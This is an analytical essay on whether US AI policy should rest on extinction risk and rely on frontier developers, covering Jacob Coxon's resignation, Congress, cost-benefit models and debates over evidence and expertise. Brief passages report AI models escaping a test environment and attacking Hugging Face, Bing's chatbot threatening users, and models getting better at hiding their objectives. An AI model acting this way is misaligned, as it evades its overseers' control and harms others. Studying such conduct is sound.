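# Should national AI policy rest on extinction risk and rely on the companies that build frontier AI?

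## The dispute and the claims that make it up

Governments that write rules for advanced artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether they should base those rules on the risk of AI killing everyone, and about how far to rely on the few companies that build the most capable systems. Both disagreements are years old, but they moved to the centre of national politics in the United States in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models.

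Coxon had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage in building a model, at OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and then for four months at Anthropic. On 8 September he wrote on X that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade ends. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, printed the post with replies from two colleagues. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making AI systems pursue what people intend), replied that "Jacob is correct here". He put the chance at more than 10% within a decade and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability. Samuel Marks, another research lead, agreed in a personal capacity. He wrote that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors, as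 Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*.

The episode is good evidence of what these people believe, but much weaker evidence that they are right. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested. That removes one motive for talking up the company's product, though he still holds equity in OpenAI. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of rivals, but he worried about what a race would force it to do later. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reports that he called the safety work at both companies inadequate to the pressure it operates under, though not fake, and objected to private companies taking such a decision alone. Hubinger's figure was a personal estimate, and other serious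 researchers put the number far lower, some at effectively zero.

Congress split, but not neatly along party lines. Solender's *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (2026) reported that dozens of members, most of them Democrats, called for urgent action within three days. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session. But one senior House Democrat, speaking anonymously, said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong", and added that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, demanded a classified briefing. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, warned that emergency legislation would lose "the race to China". The House had four working days left before members left to campaign, and eNCA's *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026) described no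 bill as close to passing.

By then the heads of the companies had joined the dispute. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay asking developers to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed within hours. Two days later President Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity "a HOAX" in posts collected in ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026).

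### The terms

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. It trains a neural network on vast amounts of text and other data, using many thousands of specialised chips, then trains it further to follow instructions and carry out tasks. It also tests the model and sells access to it. The developer sees what a model can do long before outsiders can. Nolan recounted that OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than anything it had released on 28 August 2026, and that reporters learned of it eleven days later because the company chose to tell them.

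Extinction risk is the chance that AI causes the death of all or nearly all humans. Existential risk is a wider term that also covers outcomes where humanity survives but permanently loses its chance of a good future. Catastrophic risk is the chance of very large but survivable harm, and laws usually define it by deaths or money lost. A government can require tests for catastrophic risks, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks, even if it thinks extinction is far-fetched. Loss of control, where an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot readily stop it, could lead to either extinction or a survivable catastrophe.

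Deference means accepting another party's judgement in place of one's own. A regulator defers when it permits a release because the company considers it safe, but not when it uses the company's test results to reach its own conclusion. In delegated oversight, the regulated company, or someone it chooses, does part of the regulator's work. Regulatory capture occurs when regulation is steered towards the interests of the regulated industry and away from the public's.

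### From Bletchley to the charge of capture

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a "global priority alongside other societal-scale ...". Hundreds of prominent people signed it, including Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. That November the British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration there on AI's potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute.

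The American and British governments moved away from the language of AI safety in 2025. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI when he returned to office. At the Paris AI summit in February, Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and neither government signed the closing declaration. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute that month. In June the US Commerce Department renamed its own AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

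Some observers welcomed the turn. *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, gave two reasons: scarce resources should go first to more urgent harms, and there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research. The second reason now looks weaker. According to Amodei's essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), AI models were writing most of the code at the major AI companies less than a year later. The argument about scarce resources does not depend on that forecast, and people still make it.

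The quarrel over motives broke out on 14 October 2025, when David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He said the company was "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation that was hurting startups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Anthropic had been the only major developer to back SB 53, a California law that requires more transparency from leading AI companies, and had opposed a federal bill to block state AI regulation for a decade. A week later Amodei complained of "inaccurate claims" about Anthropic's positions and said he strongly agreed with Vance on maximising AI's helpful uses (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

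Amodei answered more fully in August 2026, after Sacks repeated the charge on a podcast. He wrote that Anthropic tries to make proposals that slow down frontier companies and favour smaller ones, and pointed to exemptions for firms below a certain revenue or training budget. Sacks replied that any AI agency would become a "DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences, with long queues of models awaiting approval. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, sided with Amodei on this point, arguing that food safety rules probably do favour restaurant chains, yet San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants. The exemptions are a fair reply to a complaint about compliance costs, but they don't address the worry that the companies under the rules would also have a large role in designing the tests.

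Events had already brought the older subject back by the time Coxon's post appeared. In his June essay, Amodei cited the hacking abilities of an Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, as proof that the risks had arrived. In July, OpenAI models broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share code and models. That same month, more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers signed a letter asking for tools to slow automated AI development.

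### Three claims

Much of the argument runs together claims that a reader can judge one at a time:

- **Basis:** extinction risk should be the ground of national AI policy.
- **Delegation:** regulation of the kind now on offer would in effect hand oversight to the leading developers.
- **Expertise:** developers' technical knowledge justifies their part in making and applying the rules.

Any of these claims can be true while the others are false. A government convinced of extinction risk could license every large model through its own inspectors, which would satisfy the basis claim without delegation. A legislature that dismissed extinction risk as absurd could pass a law on cyberattacks alone and let each developer pick its own auditor, which would be delegation without the basis claim. Expertise and delegation are also separable. An agency might compel developers to explain their models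 in detail, on the ground that nobody else understands them, and still make every decision itself. Or an agency without enough engineers might accept whatever test results a company submits, even though nobody there thinks the company has earned such trust.

Sacks charges that fear of AI is being used to achieve regulatory capture, which links the case for basing policy on extinction risk to the case for relying on the companies. This is a claim about motive, and it could be true even if the danger is real. It is also hard to reconcile with what the president has said. Sacks says strict rules would benefit Anthropic by removing its competitors, while Trump asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". The same law is unlikely to do both, and the only way to tell which account is closer to the truth is to read what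 the law would require and of whom.

### Where the parties stand

A government has to decide whether to base its AI policy on extinction risk and whether to rely on developers. Relying on developers here means letting them, or evaluators they choose, decide whether a model is safe enough to build or release. These two choices produce four possible positions, and few parties to the dispute fit neatly into one of them.

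Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar fit this description best. Their bill of 23 September would permanently ban superintelligence. According to the summary in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026), the bill's definition includes any system able to carry out "the destruction or disempowerment of humanity". A new federal department would have to approve other advanced systems before deployment. Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, so its sponsors draw on insiders' knowledge without giving the companies a say in policy.

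Amodei is harder to place, and he rejects the position his critics assign him. In his June essay he asks for binding law modelled on aviation. It would require third-party testing for four risks (cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three) and give the government power to block a release. The third party could be an agency or a private body that the government authorises and inspects. He reserves stronger measures for when AI looks like "a threat to humanity rather than 'just' a threat to public safety". He therefore bases the case for law now on catastrophic risk and treats extinction as a reason to prepare. In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, dismissed the picture of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, arguing that the size of the risk depends on how people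 build and govern the technology. He also warns there against trusting big tech companies to regulate themselves, as Stanton (2026) noted in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, a report on what might change when Democrats take control of Congress in January. So far the proposals have had "a chilly reception outside Anthropic", in the words of Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*.

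The White House denies the extinction risk outright. It has never said that it relies on developers, and Trump's stated view is that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. His administration temporarily banned one of Anthropic's more advanced models, but the security review it introduced in August is voluntary, which leaves most decisions with the companies by default. Sacks has portrayed the alarm as the work of a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex". According to Basu's *I am the Hoax Buster* (2026), Trump added his own grievances to a view already spreading among his Silicon Valley allies, that the panic is manufactured. Some Republicans in Congress distrust the largest AI companies as much as they doubt the warnings, according to Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026). That distrust need not lead them to demand oversight.

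Critics on the left also distrust the companies but draw a different lesson. In *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, Wimbish and Dayen (2026) ask why anyone should panic when existing laws are available. They suggest that Anthropic and OpenAI's heavy spending may explain the call for a slowdown better than concern for safety does, and they describe coordination among the largest firms as "cartelization". In *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) says Trump is foolish to refuse regulation but would not let Anthropic and OpenAI design it.

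| | Rely on developers' judgement | Do not rely on it |
|---|---|---|
| **Extinction risk is the basis** | No party claims this position; Sacks attributes something close to it to Anthropic | Sanders and Casar |
| **Extinction risk is not the basis** | The White House, by default and without saying so | Amodei's June proposal, which keeps a role for private evaluators; Wimbish and Dayen |

Critics of "doomer" regulation most often attack the position in the top left cell, which no one openly defends. The delegation claim could still be true, because a law can hand oversight to the companies regardless of what its sponsors intend.

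### Which evidence bears on which claim

The basis claim requires an argument about how much weight a small chance of an enormous loss deserves, and an estimate of that chance. Surveys and forecasts provide numbers, while laboratory tests and recorded incidents show whether AI systems already behave in ways that could lead to extinction. If talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that people suffer now, that counts against the claim even if the risk is real. Evidence on the delegation claim comes from the texts of laws and bills, lobbying records, and interviews with the people who negotiated the legislation. The expertise claim depends on how far governments can trust knowledgeable parties with a stake in the answer. Relevant evidence includes the record of other industries that checked themselves and what outsiders have found when AI developers gave them access.

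Insider warnings such as Coxon's and Hubinger's belong on both sides of this division. They support the basis claim only to the extent that people inside the companies know something outsiders do not. A government that gives the warnings weight for that reason accepts part of the expertise claim, but it can still refuse the companies any say over the rules.

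## How much a small chance of extinction should count in policy

Many people who want governments to act on extinction risk do not think extinction is likely, but they think even a small chance of it is enough to justify action because the loss would be so large. Economists express this idea as expected value. They multiply the size of a loss by its probability, then compare the result with the cost of making the loss less probable. American agencies already use this method to decide whether rules on car safety or air pollution are worth their cost.

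### A worked example

The calculation requires a dollar value for reducing the risk of death. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) sets it at $14.2 million per life, a figure that took effect in March 2026. This value comes from what people pay for small reductions in their risk of dying, or the extra wages they demand for small increases, so it doesn't measure what anyone would accept in exchange for certain death. At $14.2 million per life, an average person would pay $1,420 to cut their chance of dying by 0.01 percentage points, or one in 10,000.

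If a measure cut the chance of AI-caused extinction by the same 0.01 percentage points in a country of 340 million people, it would save 34,000 lives in expectation, worth about $483 billion. That is far more than the measure would cost if it took $20 billion from the economy. If it were a hundred times less effective, it would save 340 lives in expectation, worth $4.8 billion. It would then cost about four times what it delivered, but no existing test could distinguish it from the more effective measure.

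A measure might also raise the risk, perhaps by holding back careful developers while careless ones take the lead. An increase of 0.01 percentage points would mean 34,000 more expected deaths, on top of the money spent on compliance. If a government thinks there is a 55% chance that a measure cuts the risk by 0.01 points and a 45% chance that it adds the same amount, it should expect to save 3,400 lives. If the percentages are reversed, it should expect to lose 3,400. Large stakes are therefore not a reason to act without a view on whether the measure would lower or raise the risk.

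The dollar value placed on a life can also change the answer. Richard Posner, an American judge, applied the method to the risk that a particle accelerator might destroy the Earth, and put the cost of human extinction at $600 trillion. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), he valued each life at $50,000, based on people's willingness to pay to avoid very unlikely deaths, and doubled the total to account for future generations. The article argues that $35,000 would have been just as well founded. At $50,000 each, the 34,000 lives in the example are worth $1.7 billion.

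Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, stay closer to official practice. They consider a package of American measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters, and suppose that it lowers the chance of a catastrophe killing at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points over a decade. That would save 181,500 American lives in expectation. Even with a low value of $7 million per life and a steep discount for later benefits, they put the benefit at $646 billion, against a cost of under $400 billion. The weak point is the assumed 0.1-point reduction, which they defend mostly by calling it a low bar. AI safety accounts for at most $10 billion of the projected cost, and most of the rest goes on pandemics, so the result is weak evidence about AI measures on their own.

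Shulman and Thornley deliberately give future generations almost no role in their argument. Longtermists, who hold that shaping the far future is a moral priority, often argue that extinction would be terrible chiefly because it would prevent vast numbers of future lives. Shulman and Thornley reply that this reasoning would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today for tiny reductions in risk, and that no democratic government could impose those sacrifices and keep its voters' support. The ordinary cost-benefit case requires no such commitment, but it does require probability estimates.

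### How much to spend

The Stanford economist Charles Jones gives the most developed version of the calculation in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025). He begins with Covid-19. The United States gave up about 4% of a year's GDP in response to a disease that threatened to kill about 0.3% of people, and many experts think AI poses at least as great a danger over the next decade.

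In his model, a representative person divides their income between consumption and reducing the risk. At the end of a period, ten years in the baseline, extinction either happens or doesn't, and the more people have spent, the less likely it is. The best share of income to spend, *s*, satisfies

*s* / (1 − *s*) = *η* × *δ* × *V*

Here *η* is the percentage fall in the risk when spending rises by 1%, *δ* is the risk itself, and *V* is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. Jones starts with cautious guesses of 0.01 for *η*, 1% for *δ* and 180 for *V* (a life valued at $10 million, divided by annual consumption of $56,000). Multiplying the three suggests that spending about 1.8% of GDP could be worthwhile.

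The full model lets the risk and the effectiveness of spending change as spending rises. Its baseline assumes a 1% risk if nobody does anything, half of which no amount of money could remove. Spending an entire year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part. Future generations count for nothing. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade, which brings the risk down from 1% to 0.67%. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

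| Assumption | Best share of GDP to spend each year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Risk is 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP would eliminate only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| The danger arrives after 20 years instead of 10 | 10.2% |
| One future generation, as large as the present one, also counts | 29.5% |

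Jones then ran the model 10 million times with randomly drawn values, including a risk between zero and 2%. The right amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in a third of them. For the United States, 1% of GDP is more than $310 billion a year, as Gilson (2026) worked out in an interview with Jones.

Those zeros matter as much as the average. They occur when the risk is very low or when money does little to reduce it. In Jones's model, with everything else at the baseline, the first dollar isn't worth spending if the risk is below roughly a quarter of 1%. If the risk is roughly 1%, a country should spend more than most governments devote to health care. The model also assumes that spending never backfires by raising the risk, so it is a better guide to research budgets than to regulation.

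It also assumes that somebody will build advanced AI. Whether to build it at all is a separate question, and economists' answers vary widely. In slides on an earlier model, Jones (2025) considered AI that brings very fast growth and a one-time chance of killing everyone. Under one standard assumption about how much people value extra consumption, society should accept up to a 33% chance of extinction. If people who are already rich gain little from more goods, the limit drops to 2% or less. It rises back to 25% if the AI also halves death rates, because people are then trading one risk of dying for another. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, assume that AI would raise growth to 30% a year and still find an immediate extinction risk acceptable only below 0.28%. These limits differ by more than a hundredfold, and that range does not include uncertainty about the actual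 risk.

### The case against using the probabilities

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think policy should not rest on estimates of extinction risk from AI because the estimates are too unreliable. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) starts from the principle that a legitimate government should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that forbids companies to release their models openly, for example, deprives people who would have used them and owes those people an explanation. It can cite an expert's estimate of a 10% risk as that explanation only if the expert can justify the number.

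They see three ways to justify a probability, two of which are past cases and theory. Insurers can price a driver's risk from past cases because they have records of thousands of similar drivers. Extinction by AI has no comparable set of cases. People have proposed the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, but none of these helps a forecaster estimate whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Astronomers can use theory to estimate the chance of a catastrophic asteroid strike, which nobody has ever observed, because physics connects the size of asteroids to how often they hit, but no accepted theory connects anything measurable about AI to human extinction.

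That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among forecasters with strong records. Spread evenly over the years, those figures come to about 0.4% and 0.05% per decade. Jones's cut-off lies between them, so under his model a government that trusts the AI experts should spend heavily and one that trusts the forecasters should spend nothing.

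Narayanan and Kapoor argue that track records can't show which forecasters to trust, even in principle, because overestimates of rare disasters barely affect a forecaster's score. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1% and so greatly overstates the chance of one-in-a-million events. Telling from their scores that the other forecaster is better would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another. Narayanan and Kapoor add that people who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to study it, which could raise the experts' estimates.

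The last part of the objection is that if a guessed probability is multiplied by a gigantic loss, almost any probability will justify almost any policy, as in Pascal's wager, where an infinite reward makes belief in God rational however unlikely God is. Narayanan and Kapoor still want governments to act, but they reject restrictions on AI development and favor measures that make sense across a range of estimates and help even if the risk is negligible.

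Some of this is now out of date, because since 2024 the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models has given forecasters a real case of AI systems escaping control. That case is relevant to one step on the route to extinction, but there are still no cases of the later steps, in which such a system defeats every human response.

### What the critics of that case say

In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, a direct reply, law professor Tokson (2024) first objects to the principle of legitimacy, arguing that reasonable people reject the beliefs behind many laws and that governments regulated pandemics and genetically modified organisms without precise odds. Tokson also argues that history offers evidence about the risk. A forecaster can estimate the probability of the catastrophe by multiplying estimates for its three parts: AI surpasses people in general ability, its aims diverge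 from theirs, and the less capable species dies out. Each part has some precedent, from chess programs that beat every human to species that people have driven extinct.

The first point is stronger than the second. Breaking the problem up makes it easier to see where two people disagree, but multiplying three loosely grounded guesses produces another guess, and the errors compound.

A more basic reply is that declining to act also involves an estimate. If a government rejects a $10 billion safety rule as too expensive, it is implicitly estimating, at the official price of a life, that the rule would cut the risk of extinction by less than about 0.0002 percentage points. The government may never write that number down, and it has no more evidence for it than the forecasters have for theirs. As a reader commented under Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, uncertainty applies to both sides. If nobody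 can forecast extinction, nobody can be confident that restricting AI development would make it more likely, yet the essay says it probably would.

The two authors partly answer this. They place the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict other people's freedom, so they don't weigh the two kinds of error equally. That is a respectable argument against bans, but a much weaker one against public spending on safety research or a duty to report accidents, which restrict hardly anyone.

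Another reader raised a problem for both sides: a government choosing a policy needs to know how much it would change the risk, and an overall probability of doom doesn't show this. Someone who puts the risk at 20% and someone who puts it at 1% could agree that a given law wouldn't change it. Analysts can estimate the danger from asteroids if nobody intervenes, but that baseline is unclear for AI because companies already work on making their systems controllable in order to sell them.

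### Believing in the danger and opposing the rules

Some people accept that AI could cause extinction and still expect regulation to make matters worse. Governments answer to their own voters at the next election, while most of the harm from extinction would fall on people abroad and future generations. Governments also want advanced AI for their armed forces, so they could restrict civilian developers but exempt military programmes, leaving the most dangerous uses of the technology and few of its benefits. The usual precedent is nuclear power, where governments regulated reactors strictly while building thousands of warheads. Good intentions offer limited protection against bad results, as the environmental reviews that American campaigners won in 1970 now also delay wind and solar farms.

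Delaying AI would also lead to deaths if AI would bring the medical advances its developers promise. Before the COVID-19 pandemic, about 0.7% of the world's people died each year. In the extreme case where advanced AI would soon prevent all of those deaths, a one-year pause would have to cut the risk of extinction by about 0.7 percentage points to prevent as many expected deaths among people now alive as it would cause. If AI would prevent only a tenth of those deaths, the pause would have to cut the risk by about 0.07 percentage points.

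Supporters of regulation answer that the companies' incentives are also bad, since each fears that a rival will go ahead if it stops. They are right that a flawed regulator can still improve on an unregulated race. But the argument that regulation could backfire seriously weakens any inference from "the risk is high" to "regulate". That argument is most plausible against measures that shift control of the technology or slow only some developers, and least plausible against a requirement to publish test results.

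### Rules for choosing without a probability

If the probabilities are too weak to use, a government needs another way to decide. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (Sunstein, 2024) draws on the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk, where people can assign odds to the possible outcomes, and uncertainty, where they can list the outcomes but not the odds.

Regulators can sometimes decide from the range of outcomes alone, which Sunstein calls breakeven analysis. If a rule costs $100 million and its benefits are between $150 million and $5 billion, an agency should adopt it even without knowing where in that range they fall. This method doesn't work when the possible outcomes range from no harm to human extinction. Agencies can also wait for better information, which can eventually turn uncertainty into a risk whose probability can be estimated, but any harm that occurs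 in the meantime counts against waiting.

Under the precautionary principle, governments should guard against serious dangers before there is proof of them. Its strictest form is maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Sunstein illustrates it with an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. With option A, you either receive $100 or get shot. With option B, you receive either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea of the odds, B looks sensible.

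Maximin looks sensible in the example because three conditions that the philosopher John Rawls set for using it are met. The odds are unknown, the chooser cares little about the extra $50, and the bad outcome is intolerable. Gardiner adds that the threat must be realistic. AI arguably meets the first and third conditions. The second is harder to meet because the possible gains include cures for diseases that kill millions of people, which few would consider minor. Sunstein warns against maximin where eliminating the worst case would impose high costs, give up large benefits or "miracles", or create uncertain risks of its own. In *Maximin* (2020), Sunstein had called the rule in general "a terrible idea for regulatory policy", though attractive in some circumstances.

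Tokson thinks AI is a prime example of those circumstances. But maximin helps only if the cautious option has a better worst case. If a restriction could hand the lead to a reckless developer, as the backfire argument holds, extinction is the worst case with or without the restriction, and maximin cannot rank the two options. Sunstein argued more generally in *The Paralyzing Principle* that there are risks on every side, so a government that tried to guard against all of them would have to rule out every option, including inaction.

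A more modest approach is to look for measures that do well under every estimate of the risk, such as pandemic prevention. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Cutting the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would then be worth $32 billion a year, more than their proposed measures cost. The measures would be worth funding even if AI never helped anyone build a virus, and the possibility of an AI-designed plague strengthens the case for them. Many measures of this kind build resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand an attack or recover from it, through vaccines, early detection or better-defended computer networks. Resilience doesn't depend on controlling what developers do, but it works much better against people misusing AI than against an AI system that can anticipate the defences.

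Narayanan and Kapoor ask for policies that help even if the risk is negligible, but such policies may be too weak. A reader replied that they should also be good enough if the risk is high. A fire extinguisher, for example, is worth having in any building but may not put out a large fire.

### The dispute over "evidence-based" policy

The same disagreement affects what lawmakers should have to know before they act. It came to a head in September 2024 over SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety requirements on frontier developers. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024), 17 researchers, including Narayanan, asked that "highly committal" policy meet a high standard of evidence about the risks it addresses. They warned that major legislation might do more harm than good without a clear understanding of those risks, and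 wanted research on marginal risk, the danger AI adds beyond that of existing tools such as search engines. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that month, saying that AI policy had to rest on empirical evidence.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue against this standard because the existing evidence is lopsided. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot began threatening users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Harms that are easy to measure get studied first, and a disaster without precedent leaves no data until it happens. For example, the space shuttle Challenger launched successfully nine times before it was destroyed on its tenth launch.

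The paper also compares calls for more evidence with the tactics of tobacco and fossil-fuel companies, which spent decades insisting that the science was unsettled, and notes that five of the statement's 17 signatories had unlisted company affiliations. The comparison has some force, but it is imperfect because tobacco companies denied a danger that their products were visibly causing, while several AI companies advertise one that has not yet occurred and that their critics suspect them of exaggerating. People with an interest in the outcome can distort the evidence to make a risk look larger or smaller.

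The most useful part of the paper is its distinction between substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, and process rules, which govern how they go about it. Casper and colleagues concede that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive rules. They think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because registration, risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection produce the missing evidence. They list 15 such measures. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine and the United States one, a national institute for studying AI.

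They call the downside of registering large models practically negligible, since the worst result is some unnecessary paperwork. That is fair for registration, but some other items on the list, such as mandatory outside assessments, cost more and raise harder questions about who does the assessing.

The two camps disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Bommasani and colleagues also want more transparency, early warning systems and perhaps a registry of capable models, but they want further study of much of the design, while their critics would legislate now. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned after the veto, narrows the gap further by counting modelling, simulations, adversarial testing and the history of other technologies as evidence, alongside harms that have already happened. By that definition, lawmakers could act before anyone is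 hurt, though a forecaster's unsupported probability estimate would still not be enough.

The statement's other proposal was a blueprint that matches possible developments, such as a model acquiring a specific dangerous ability, to policy responses agreed in advance. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, noted that this closely resembles the "if-then commitments" that people worried about catastrophe had been promoting, which require a developer to put safeguard Y in place if its model can do X. A legislature could, for example, require stronger security for any model that can guide a novice through making a biological weapon, and leave all other models alone. People can vote for this law whether they expect that ability next year or never, because it requires nothing until a model has it.

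Conditional rules take effect when tests find that a model has a dangerous ability, so policymakers don't have to agree on the probability of extinction. That is a large improvement, but the rules work only if the warning comes early enough. A dangerous ability may appear halfway through training, months before anyone planned to test for it, or the test may miss it. The company training the model will usually be the first to know, and it will have a product launch that depends on the result.

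## When governments should rely on experts who have a stake

Governments have good reason to consult developers when writing AI rules, because developers know things that nobody else can find out without their help. They see early what a model can do, know which data and methods went into it, and hold unpublished test results. Legislators without that knowledge may regulate the wrong thing.

Many laws and bills identify frontier models by a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a rule applies. Developers then began making "reasoning" models, which gain much of their ability from further training after the main run. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, notes that these models would have fallen below many of the older thresholds even though they were plainly at the frontier. Ball also lists safety tasks for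 which only a developer can take primary responsibility, such as checking training data for security flaws, hardening a model against attempts to bypass its safeguards, and watching for illicit requests. Outsiders can inspect this work, but they depend on the developer to do it.

A government's lack of knowledge can also be a reason to legislate less. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues that legislators cannot gather the detailed, fast-changing information that good technology rules require. Agencies that are short of experts turn to industry experts, and the rules end up protecting established firms. Dickinson would leave most of the work to general law, such as liability for negligence and fraud. So the knowledge gap alone doesn't show that developers should help write the rules.

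Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, accept that developers are best placed to improve safety practices but have incentives that conflict with the public interest. They would start with broad principles, such as requiring frontier systems to be safe and secure, and have regulators and third parties closely monitor how companies apply them. The government would add more specific rules as it learned more. The plan assumes that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. That is plausible, since an inspector can notice that a test is missing without being able to design one. But the plan fails if the company controls what the inspector sees, because the company would then decide for itself what counts as safe and secure.

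### What a developer can and cannot answer

A government might ask a developer what its system does, how likely the system is to cause harm, and how much risk is acceptable. A company that calls a model "safe to release" answers all three questions at once, but its technical knowledge supports only part of that answer.

Whether a model could help people grow dangerous viruses is a technical question, and its developer is well placed to answer it. The developer can question the model with the safeguards switched off, or compare novices who use it with novices who don't. But even here the developer's knowledge has limits. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic has told investors its ability to measure how well its models are aligned may decline, because the models have become better at hiding their objectives.

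The chance that an AI model will cause an epidemic depends largely on facts outside the company that built it: how many people want to start one, whether they could get the supplies, and how soon doctors would notice. Intelligence agencies and epidemiologists know more about these than machine-learning engineers do. Developers have more of the relevant knowledge about loss of control, because it would start inside their own systems, but they, like everyone else, have no past cases of human extinction to learn from.

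Knowing how to train neural networks doesn't give someone special insight into how much risk is acceptable. The answer depends on how people weigh new medicines against a chance of disaster, and on who gets the benefits and who bears the danger. Aviation separates this judgement from the technical one. American regulators decided that any failure that would destroy an airliner should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours, and engineers work out whether a design meets that limit.

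The United States currently leaves AI companies much of the decision about how much danger everyone else should accept. On 29 September 2026, six of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a one-page White House accord. It calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight, but Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves".

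### Why a standard of proof involves values

Even the technical part of the work involves choices about acceptable risk. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued this in 1953, and his reasoning is now called the argument from inductive risk. Evidence never completely proves a scientific hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, Rudner said we should demand far better evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

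The same problem arises in testing an AI model. Suppose 50 novices attempt a laboratory task with the model's help and 17 succeed, while 10 of another 50 succeed without it. If the model made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large more than one time in ten. The usual scientific threshold is one in twenty, so the developer could truthfully report no statistically significant effect. A health minister could conclude from the same results that the model may have raised the success rate from 20% to 34%. The usual threshold mainly limits false alarms, so someone more worried about missing a real danger would choose a different one or insist on a larger trial.

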